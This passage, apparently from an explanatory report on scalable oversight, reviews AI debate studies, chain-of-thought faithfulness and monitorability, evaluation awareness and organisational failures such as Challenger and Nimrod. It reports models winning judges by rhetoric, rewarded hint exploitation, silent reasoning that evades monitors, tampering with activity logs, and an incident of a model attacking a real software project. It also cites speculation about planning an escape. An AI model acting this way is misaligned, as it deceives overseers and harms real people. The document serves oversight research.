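Carro and colleagues also combined the verdicts of several judges. Among people, a vote weighted by confidence was right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% afterwards, the highest final accuracy for human judges in the study. These votes reused answers from the other experiments, so they don't independently confirm that debate works. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked and 62.2% after.

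The AI judges began with conflicting beliefs by design. Voting among them produced no significant improvement, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Forcing three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In same-model panels of three that didn't have to agree, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time.

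More varied panels did better. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% for seven judges drawn from different models, while accuracy for seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. This fits the evidence that copies of one model share errors, but the varied judges also had different personas, which may explain part of the difference.

### How far rhetoric can move a verdict

A debater may also win by sounding better than its opponent. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured this with detective stories whose culprits were known. In each debate, one AI system accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then had one side use one of four rhetorical techniques, such as unnecessary length or technical-sounding language, and left the other side's arguments unchanged.

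Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. Before the study, Liu and colleagues had kept only altered debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges. The average therefore describes rhetoric selected for its effect, and ordinary attempts might do less. However, training a model against a judge is also a kind of selection, and Kenton and colleagues saw both Alice and Bob develop rhetoric without being asked to.

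Speaking order seemed to matter even more. People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and the order was fixed within each, so the two in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier.

Some people resisted the rhetoric better than others. Those who correctly identified the side using a rhetorical technique chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. People who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who cited other things, such as motive. Directing judges to the physical evidence might therefore help, but the people who cited it chose to do so and may already have been better judges.

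### Letting the debaters agree

If debate encourages rhetoric, AI advisers might do better by trying to resolve their disagreement. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with cooperation on 620 difficult academic questions on which two models disagreed and one of them was right. In debate, each model defended its first answer for five turns. In the cooperative version, the models looked for the specific claim their disagreement depended on, and either could change its answer.

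With two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, cooperation led to the right answer 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% for debate, and did better in ten of twelve comparisons. When the researchers varied the judge for one pair of advisers, cooperation beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with stronger ones.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, contributed very little to the cooperative results. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and when they did, the judge accepted their answer 605 times out of 607. Always trusting the better adviser in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than cooperation. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are honest and warn that they can agree on a wrong answer. The method might combine honest experts' knowledge, but it gives an overseer almost no protection against advisers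 that share an error or try to mislead it.

### Does truth have an advantage?

Irving and colleagues proposed that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, a judge who hears both sides should usually choose the truthful one. The experiments give only modest support for this when the judge can't check the claims. People were right 58% of the time about unfamiliar science and about half the time in the detective stories. The weak judges of academic questions did no better than chance.

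Kenton and colleagues tested part of the premise by training Bob with the answer key. He learned to judge whether Alice was right fairly well when his reward depended only on that, but he improved slowly when he had to persuade the judge of the right verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too reluctant to change its mind.

Training can work with a smaller advantage, because it only needs to reward right answers more than wrong ones on average. Suppose the judge approves 70% of right solutions and 50% of wrong ones. Being right then raises Alice's average reward by 0.2. If she finds a writing style that gets 95% of solutions approved whether or not they are right, being right no longer raises her reward. A critic who points out real errors can lead the judge to reject wrong solutions again, even if the critic often attacks right ones unfairly. Kenton and colleagues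 suspect that something like this let Alice keep learning mathematics instead of persuasion, though they don't fully understand why debate kept the judge reliable.

Deception has an advantage in training because ways of convincing the judge carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When the researchers used only a fifth of the problems, the model trained on the answer key did much worse on new problems than on those it had practised. The gap in reward was smaller for the model trained on the judge's verdicts. The same trick for exploiting the judge may work on every problem, even though each requires different mathematics.

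Debate training also relies on both sides trying to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that models with harmful aims could cooperate to fool the judge, so they propose starting debate training before a model develops such aims. No one has shown that this kind of training works on fuzzy tasks, where rhetoric may be harder to tell from sound reasoning. None of these experiments had debaters break a long argument into smaller claims, which the theorems require for work too long to check. The judges could read each exchange in full, which the reviewer of four hundred experiments can't do.

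## Whether the written reasoning is the real reasoning

Suppose the reviewer of the safety report had time to read everything the twenty assistants wrote. One assistant approved the report's statistics, and in its written reasoning it checked the sample sizes, recalculated two averages and found no mistakes. But the report also mentions a famous statistician's endorsement, and the assistant may have approved the statistics for that reason alone. In that case, its written reasoning describes a check that had no effect on its verdict.

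A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its final answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which this text reflects what determined the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness from legibility, which is whether a person can read and follow the reasoning. A third property, monitorability, is the degree to which an observer can tell what a model is doing, such as whether it is about to cause harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also counts evidence from a model's actions and outputs toward monitorability, but the written reasoning is often the most informative evidence.

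A model's reasoning can have one of these properties without the others. The assistant's reasoning about the statistics is legible but may be unfaithful. If it had reached its verdict by reasoning in a private shorthand, that reasoning would be faithful but illegible. Another assistant might give a muddled account of its calculations, yet write "this test keeps failing, so I'll report that it passed" whenever it is about to lie. A reader could catch those lies even though the reasoning is only partly faithful.

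Monitorability may be enough for an overseer who only wants to stop certain kinds of misconduct, but an overseer who trusts a verdict because the reasoning behind it is sound also needs that reasoning to be faithful.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can't yet read a model's internal computation well enough to compare it with its written reasoning, so they add something to the question that may change the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

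1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. Researchers ask the question again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to C, they conclude that the hint influenced it.
4. They check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of these switches in which the model acknowledges the hint. If a model switches to the hinted answer on 200 of 1,000 questions and acknowledges the hint on 50 of them, its rate is 50 out of 200, or 25%.

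*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how the method developed. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that suggested answers and other biasing features of a prompt could change a model's answer without the model mentioning them. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. If a model still gives the same answer, the answer probably didn't depend on the part that was changed or removed. They found that how much answers depended on the reasoning varied widely between tasks.

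In 2025 Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to test two reasoning models, which are models trained to write long chains of thought. When a hint changed the model's answer, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. However, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such hints significantly more often than non-reasoning models.

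Young extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference. Two 32-billion-parameter models scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

The result also depends on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young classified the same 10,276 responses in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer. In the other, keyword rules counted any mention of the hint as acknowledgment, and a panel of three other models judged unclear cases.

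| Content of the hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
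| All hints | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The gap is largest for the professor's opinion. A model can write that a professor favours C, then argue for C on other grounds without stating that the opinion determined its answer. This counts as faithful under the keyword rules, but a judge looking for dependence may not accept it. Looking for dependence is more useful for the reviewer, since a passing reference to the famous statistician wouldn't reveal that the endorsement determined the verdict.

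Such choices make it hard to compare studies. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's main measurement, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the model may have changed between the studies. So the higher score doesn't show that models became more faithful.

Which text the overseer reads also matters. A reasoning model writes its chain of thought first and then a separate answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the model's answer, and searched both texts for references to the hint. In 55.4% of cases, the model referred to the hint in its chain of thought but not in its answer. The reverse happened in only 0.5%. An overseer who reads only the assistants' final explanations would miss much of what their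 chains of thought contain.

Hint tests can reveal unfaithful reasoning but can't establish that reasoning is faithful. A model that mentions the hint may still misreport whatever else affected its answer. The tests can also make a model look less faithful than it is. A model that could have given either of two answers might have switched without the hint, in which case there was no influence to report.

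### Reasoning too long to do silently

Following a hint takes almost no thought, but hard tasks may require written reasoning. Most language models produce text one token at a time, and compute each token using a fixed number of layers. If a task needs more sequential steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The text is then part of the computation, like the figures a person writes down when doing long division. If this argument is right, a model couldn't carry out a complicated plan to sabotage an experiment without writing some of it down.

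Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2025) called reading this text a promising but imperfect safety method and warned that the opportunity might be fragile. One reason is that developers could build models that reason in strings of numbers instead of words. Even for ordinary models, the argument shows only that they must write something, not that people will understand it. UK AISI describes the written reasoning of today's models as usually, but not always, legible.

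Some evidence suggests that written reasoning exposes misconduct that actions alone don't. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a 2026 forum post, describes a test in which OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra looks for sabotage in records of other AI systems' work. With a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, it caught 54% of the sabotage when it saw only the actions and 99% when it also saw the written reasoning. GPT-5.5, an earlier model, did about equally well. The large difference suggests that the reasoning in those records was highly monitorable, whether or not it was complete.

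The main evidence against relying on this argument is that models can do more and more without writing anything down. The same post estimates how long a person would need for tasks that a model gets right half the time without written reasoning. The estimate was 3 minutes for GPT-5.5 and probably between 15 and 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra. The same project had earlier forecast about 7 minutes by 2028.

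The estimate for Astra is rough, because the model got nearly everything right on 10 of the 37 sets of tasks and the collection had too few long tasks. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate for short-answer tasks from 150 minutes to 19. The range for GPT-5.5 is also wide, from under a minute to about an hour. But the improvement over GPT-5.5 doesn't depend on the imaginary tasks. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 sets, and accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 39% to 77%.

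Astra is much less reliable on tasks near the upper end of its range. Requiring success 80% of the time instead of half the time lowers the estimate to between one and two minutes. A plan with many silent steps would often fail, which gives an overseer some protection.

Text can help a model without containing any reasoning. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each mathematics question, Astra's accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points. The numbers were unrelated to the problem, but they gave the model more room to calculate before answering. Text that a model writes could do the same while appearing to explain something else. However, OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

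Commenters on the post disagreed about how much can go wrong in a few minutes of silent reasoning. One thought four minutes was enough for a model to consider whether to escape and which harmless-looking steps might help, and that the model could repeat such thoughts throughout a long task. Another replied that if AI companies were moderately competent, an hour or less wouldn't be enough to plan a large project or get past good monitors, but still found the trend extremely concerning.

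A hard task may force a model to write out much of its reasoning, but a bias that takes only one step can stay out of the written reasoning. An assistant needs very little thought to go easy on a report because its author is famous, or because the reviewer seems to want a favourable verdict. The reviewer therefore has to worry about these biases as well as misconduct that takes hours of planning.

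### A measured decline

In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how people might lose the ability to oversee AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute then tracked several of the properties that oversight depends on as it tested new models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of these properties are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

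*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps. The limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a particular subject out of their reasoning when told to, though they had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no figure for how often models do it in ordinary use.

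Developers report a similar decline. Google DeepMind found its Gemini 4 Argon less monitorable than earlier versions, and OpenAI found the same of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, but that nobody intended this (Mills, 2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*). Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 paper on monitorability and was then at OpenAI, wrote that he was "deeply worried" by the trend, according to the technology news site The Stack.

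OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models reason without writing and how well they can control what they write. Models that were better at predicting text were also better at silent reasoning, and some design changes improved it too. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the chain of thought. Neither measure is the same as monitorability, but the researchers expect both trends to make models harder to monitor as they become more capable.

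Training on the visible reasoning can also make it less informative, for example when developers penalise a model for writing things a monitor objects to. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) tried to reverse such damage by rewarding models for reasoning that carried more information about their own answers, without using a monitor or any labels. Monitorability improved in all three models whose reasoning earlier training had degraded. This is encouraging, but reasoning can predict an answer without showing what caused it. If the assistant always praises the statistics before approving them, the praise predicts the approval even if the endorsement caused both.

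The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. OpenAI's agents sometimes tried to tamper with records of their own activity, and when they did, their written reasoning was still transparent. But the institute sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own.

### When the model suspects a test

Written reasoning has also exposed a problem with track records. In one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

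As calculated earlier, 300 good results in a row rule out failure rates above about 1%, but only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Suppose the model suspected a test in 96% of those cases, and that we can't infer from them how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. Then only the other 12 results count, and they rule out only failure rates above about 22%.

This is close to the worst case. A model that considers whether it is being tested may decide that it isn't, or may behave the same either way. It may also have the same suspicion in real use, which would make the tests more representative than they seem. But the model may have suspected a test in some of the remaining 12 cases without writing that down.

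An overseer therefore needs to know how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. The forum user cheema argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that if models behaved the same whether or not they suspected a test, a property cheema calls evaluation invariance, people could trust tests even when models recognised them. Anthropic looked for signs of awareness inside Mythos 5.2 as well as in its text. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, an investigator found evidence that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a choice. The figures for three earlier Claude models were 32% to 36%. But cheema points out that Anthropic said little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

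A model might behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing is at stake. The second seems to have happened in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a security test by the UK AI Security Institute. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

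That explanation may not have been the real reason for the attacks. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, if researchers asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The simulations suggest that the attacks were not just an honest mistake that clearer instructions would fix, although the model's written reasoning, taken at face value, could give that impression.

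Newer models behaved better in the same situation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the models improved through better training or knew they were being tested. More tests of the same kind wouldn't settle the matter, since both explanations predict good results. UK AISI likewise said it couldn't rule out that awareness of being tested had affected its tests of whether models undermine safety research.

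This uncertainty affects the arguments companies use to justify relying on their models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues, partly from experience with earlier models and the company's own assessments, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have severe hidden faults. One limitation it lists is that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

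Bad conduct in a test is harder to dismiss than good conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad conduct as important evidence of a fault even when the model states in its reasoning that the situation is simulated. The model can be wrong about that, as Mythos 5 was, and if it attacks a real software project, its belief that the developer isn't real does not make the developer any safer.

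## How organisations have relied on process, and where it failed

Long before AI systems existed, employers and regulators had to rely on work they couldn't check. Like models, people can behave differently when they know someone is judging them. Psychologists define accountability as the expectation of having to justify oneself to others. People may have to justify how they reached a decision, which is called process accountability, or how it turned out, which is called outcome accountability.

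### Experiments on accountability

Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found in 1996 that people who expected to justify their method gave better-calibrated probabilities, meaning that events they called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. They compared holding people accountable for outcomes to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which adds pressure but no guidance. However, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) reports that the people in the 1996 study who had to justify their method also took irrelevant information into account more often.

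Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and concluded that only special kinds of accountability make people think more carefully and self-critically. People need to learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion. Their audience should be well informed, interested in accuracy and in how they reached their view, and entitled to ask. People also shouldn't know what the audience thinks, because if they do, the easiest course is to agree. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment that simulated a meeting at an advertising agency, illustrates this last condition. It explains that managers who have to justify themselves may favour whatever style of decision their own department prefers, such as numbers in the research department and personal judgement in the creative one.

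*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found that process accountability beat outcome accountability only on simple tasks. In the first experiment, 131 students learned to predict how popular mobile phones were with elderly customers. The phones differed in colour, shape and number of buttons, and the students saw the correct score after each of 120 predictions. Some students expected an interview about their method (process accountability), while others expected a grade for accuracy (outcome accountability).

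In the simple version of the task, each feature added a fixed amount to a phone's popularity, apart from some random variation:

s = 1 + 3c₁ + 2c₂ + c₃,

where each c is 1 if the phone has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. In the complex version, popularity was 7 − ⅔(s − 4)², so the effect of one feature depended on the others. Adding the first feature to a phone with neither of the other two raised its score from 1 to 7. Adding it to a phone with both lowered its score from 7 to 1.

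Students who had to explain their method were more accurate on the simple task, but not on the complex one. A second experiment with 87 students had the same result. On the simple task, the typical error on a scale from 0 to 10 was 2.46 points for process accountability and 2.73 for outcome accountability. De Langhe's thesis, *Contingencies*, adds that the students who benefited were those with low scores on a reasoning test. The researchers' explanation is that people who have to justify themselves look for a rule about each feature. This works when such rules exist, but on the complex task it works better to remember whole phones and compare new ones with them.

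Even the benefit on simple tasks is uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues had people judge how poisonous imaginary bugs were, and asked some of them to justify 20 of their 250 judgements. This changed neither their accuracy nor their strategy, on simple or complex tasks. The difference from the phone experiments may partly be because Hoffmann and colleagues' comparison group wasn't accountable at all, while the one in the phone experiments was under pressure to get results, which may have made its judgements worse.

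Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, also doubt that the laboratory results apply to real organisations. In most experiments, participants didn't know what their evaluators considered a good method, so they had to prepare for any criticism. Employees usually do know, so their safest course may be to follow accepted practice even when it is poor.

### Rewarding good practice in a forecasting tournament

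Philip Tetlock's research group ran a much longer test in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 people forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Everyone in the main comparison received the same training in good forecasting practice. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three scoring systems.

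People under outcome accountability were scored only on accuracy. Under process accountability, half of the score depended on habits that had correlated with accuracy in the previous three years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources. For the other half, trained forecasters rated how useful the written explanations were and how well they applied the training. A third group was scored equally on process and accuracy.

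The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and measured the error with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. The score runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong answer.

| What the forecasters' scores depended on | Brier score of the group's average forecast | How often an explanation led a reader to change a forecast |
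|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |
| Process and accuracy | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |

On a question with two possible answers, someone who always gave the right one a 59% chance would score about 0.33. Raising that to 63% would lower the score to about 0.28. The difference is modest, and it was smaller and less consistent for individual forecasters, but it grew over the ten months.

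In every group, people who reported using the recommended practices more often were more accurate. Yet rewarding those practices worked less well than rewarding accuracy. Some of the practices may have been signs of careful thought more than causes of it, and a forecaster can add links to an explanation without thinking harder. Explanations written under process accountability were the most persuasive, but readers who changed their forecasts because of them gained no more accuracy than readers persuaded by explanations from other groups. An overseer who reads an assistant's reasoning could be misled in the same way.

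The tournament suited outcome accountability, because forecasters learned the answers to about three of their questions a month. An overseer whose verdicts nobody can check gets no such feedback. The group with mixed scores did nearly as well as the group judged on accuracy alone, so it may help to judge an overseer partly on results wherever some of its cases can be checked. However, *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, reports studies in which accountability generally didn't improve judgements about highly random or politically charged matters, and sometimes made them worse.

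### Procedures kept for show

US intelligence agencies judge their analysts mainly by process. A 2007 directive tells analysts to describe how reliable their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternative explanations. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) sets out the case for and against this. Analysts can't control world events, and people can manipulate outcome measures. When the food company H. J. Heinz paid bonuses to managers whose division earned more than the year before, some shifted shipments and payments between years to produce steady growth, at a cost to the company. But analysts who answer only for their methods may put their effort into looking rigorous, and the procedure can turn into a ritual for deflecting outside criticism.

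The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained in 1977 how this can happen without anyone planning it. Laws, professions and public opinion define what a well-run organisation looks like. A hospital or school gains trust and money by adopting the expected departments, plans and procedures, whether or not they improve its work. The official rules often don't fit the practical problems staff face, so the organisation keeps the rules on paper and lets staff work differently. Managers avoid close inspection because it would expose the gap, and assume that everyone is acting in good faith. Outsiders then see a procedure that has little influence on the results.

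Inspection may not close the gap. The accounting scholar Michael Power described in *The Audit Society* (1997) how auditors, who can't recheck everything an organisation does, came to check its system for controlling its own work. This takes much less work, and it is useful if the system catches mistakes. But organisations learn to produce whatever records auditors want to see. Suppose 50 of the 400 experiments in the safety report are flawed and the assistants catch 60% of the flawed ones. An auditor who confirms that an assistant checked and signed off every experiment will find a perfect record, although 20 flawed experiments got through.

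### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Each booster was built in segments, and two rubber rings sealed each joint between segments. NASA and the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had been reviewing problems with these joints for years.

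Thiokol's engineers had expected the pressure at ignition to squeeze each joint shut. Tests in 1977 showed that it bent the joint open instead, which could stop the second ring from sealing. In 1980 NASA still classed the joint as "1R", a label for parts that had a backup but whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After further tests, NASA removed the R in December 1982, which meant the joint officially had no dependable backup. The shuttle's design rules required one for such parts, but NASA headquarters waived the requirement in March 1983 and the flights continued.

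President Reagan appointed the Rogers Commission to investigate the accident. It found that many engineers and managers had kept treating the second ring as a backup. One NASA system for tracking problems still listed the joint as 1R more than five weeks after the accident.

Meanwhile, gas was damaging the rings. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, it eroded one by 0.053 inches (1.3 millimetres). After more damage in 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches, while tests suggested that a ring would still seal after losing 0.095 inches. NASA accepted the risk. In April 1985, in a similar joint near the nozzle, gas eroded a first ring by 0.171 inches and damaged the second as well. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, then imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone resolved the problem. A manager at Marshall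 waived it for six consecutive flights before Challenger's last one.

Each launch had to pass four levels of review: the manufacturer, Marshall, the shuttle programme's managers in Houston, and NASA headquarters. Reviewers at each higher level relied largely on what those below them chose to pass on. The senior officials in Houston and at headquarters told the Commission that they hadn't known about the constraint or the waivers.

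On the evening before the launch, with temperatures below freezing forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. Managers at Marshall challenged their evidence. The engineers and managers compared the temperatures of flights with ring damage, which showed no clear pattern, but left out the flights without damage. The Commission later included those flights and found that the rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and the two highest levels of review never heard about the dispute.

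In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. Whenever they found damage, they measured, explained and formally accepted it, then judged the next case against what they had already accepted. She called this the normalisation of deviance. The Commission put more blame on poor communication and on Marshall's management.

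On either account, the safeguards were wrongly assumed to be independent. The second ring was supposed to work when the first one didn't, but cold and the opening of the joint could disable both. The four levels of review were supposed to catch one another's mistakes, but the upper levels depended on the same engineering analysis as the lower ones, so a fifth level given the same summaries would probably have approved the launch too.

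### Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod surveillance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan a few minutes after refuelling in mid-air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Leaked fuel had probably reached a pipe carrying very hot air in a compartment next to a fuel tank. The danger came from design decisions made decades earlier, and the safety case arguing that the aircraft was safe to fly should have exposed it.

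Three organisations worked on the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the design, wrote most of it. A team at the Ministry of Defence commissioned and approved it, and the defence research company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. In principle, a mistake by BAE would go unnoticed only if both the Ministry of Defence and QinetiQ missed it.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that nearly everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to complete rather than a search for dangers. BAE left open about 40% of the hazards it had listed and left about 30% unclassified, and it didn't disclose this at the 2004 meeting where it presented the work as finished. QinetiQ gave its approval without reading BAE's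 reports. The ministry's team relied on both companies and didn't examine the work properly itself. In late 2004, a hot-air pipe burst on another Nimrod, but nobody reconsidered the safety case in response.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft. The process depended on the people writing and checking the argument to test whether its conclusion was true, but they had started from that conclusion. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong.

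Thirty years of flying was weak evidence about this particular danger. Even 100,000 flights without a fire would be compatible with a risk of up to about three in 100,000 per flight. The air force also changed the Nimrod during those years, adding mid-air refuelling only in 1982. Similarly, an AI company that has released ten models without a disaster might expect the eleventh to be safe, even though the new model may be able to do things the others couldn't.

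### Would copies of one person do better?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in 2022 that ordinary workplaces show how badly people split up hard problems. He accepted that some work divides well, as on assembly lines and in competitive markets, and that a hundred people can get more done in a month than one person can. But decomposition also requires that no one person do a large part of the thinking. To make AI safe mainly through decomposition, people would have to divide nearly every subproblem, and a single one they couldn't divide might ruin the result.

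One critic replied that groups clearly achieve things individuals can't, and that start-ups with more employees tend to sell for more. Wentworth thought the link between headcount and sale price was mostly due to successful companies hiring more people. He pointed out that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. Neither side's examples settle the matter, because companies choose work they can divide and hire people to do it.

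Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, questioned whether evidence from human organisations applies to HCH, the ideal tree of people consulting further people. Employees want different things, and each has a reason to claim more credit than they deserve. In economists' models of firms and markets, such conflicts of interest cause most of the waste. Copies of one person would share goals, and HCH could have as many of them as it needed. Dai was fairly sceptical of HCH himself, but thought Wentworth had not explained why it would have the same problems as companies.

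Wentworth answered that even people who share a goal have trouble with credit assignment, or working out how much each part of a project contributed to the result. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people where almost nobody was trying to claim undue credit, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating. In his view, prices are useful partly because they carry information, so even people with identical goals could benefit from them.

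A commenter described a shared house during the pandemic where the residents had spent hours each week negotiating infection rules. They replaced the rules with a charge for each unit of risk that someone brought home. The residents already trusted each other to be honest, but the charge saved a great deal of argument because nobody had to understand the details of anyone else's plans. Dai replied that this kind of effort matters less in HCH, where labour is free.

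Wentworth also argued that persuasive errors can spread through the tree. Suppose someone deep in the tree ignores their question and instead sends up a message saying that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the message is convincing, the next person passes it on, whether or not it is true. This can happen without anyone being dishonest, because the messages that move up the tree are the ones people find worth repeating.

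How dangerous this is depends on how often people pass such messages on. Suppose each person consults 20 others, and one in 10,000 of the 160,000 people in the fourth layer sends such a message, making 16 messages. Suppose also that each person above passes on a fraction q of those they receive. Each message must get past three people to reach the top, so we expect 16q³ to arrive. That is two if q is one half, and 0.016 if q is one tenth. Each additional layer has 20 times as many people as the one above it but adds only one more person for a message to get past. So if q is above one in 20, adding layers increases the expected number of persuasive errors that reach the top.

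This assumes that nobody checks the messages against anything outside the tree. Another commenter suggested putting the people in a laboratory, where they could test many of the claims by experiment. Someone else proposed devoting 90% or more of the work to supervising the rest. Wentworth replied that designing such supervision seemed about as hard as the original problem.

Conflicts of interest contributed to both accidents. BAE wanted its customer to accept the safety case, and Thiokol wanted to keep NASA's business. Copies of one person would have less reason to hide open hazards or give in to a customer. But they could still shorten a warning each time they passed it upward, leave out the flights without damage, or assume that an old aircraft must be safe. Dai's reply therefore addresses one important cause of failure, but Wentworth is right that others remain.

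### Evaluators inside the company

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised this in September. In a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), Amodei compared the plan to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help to assess both its finished models and how it trains them.

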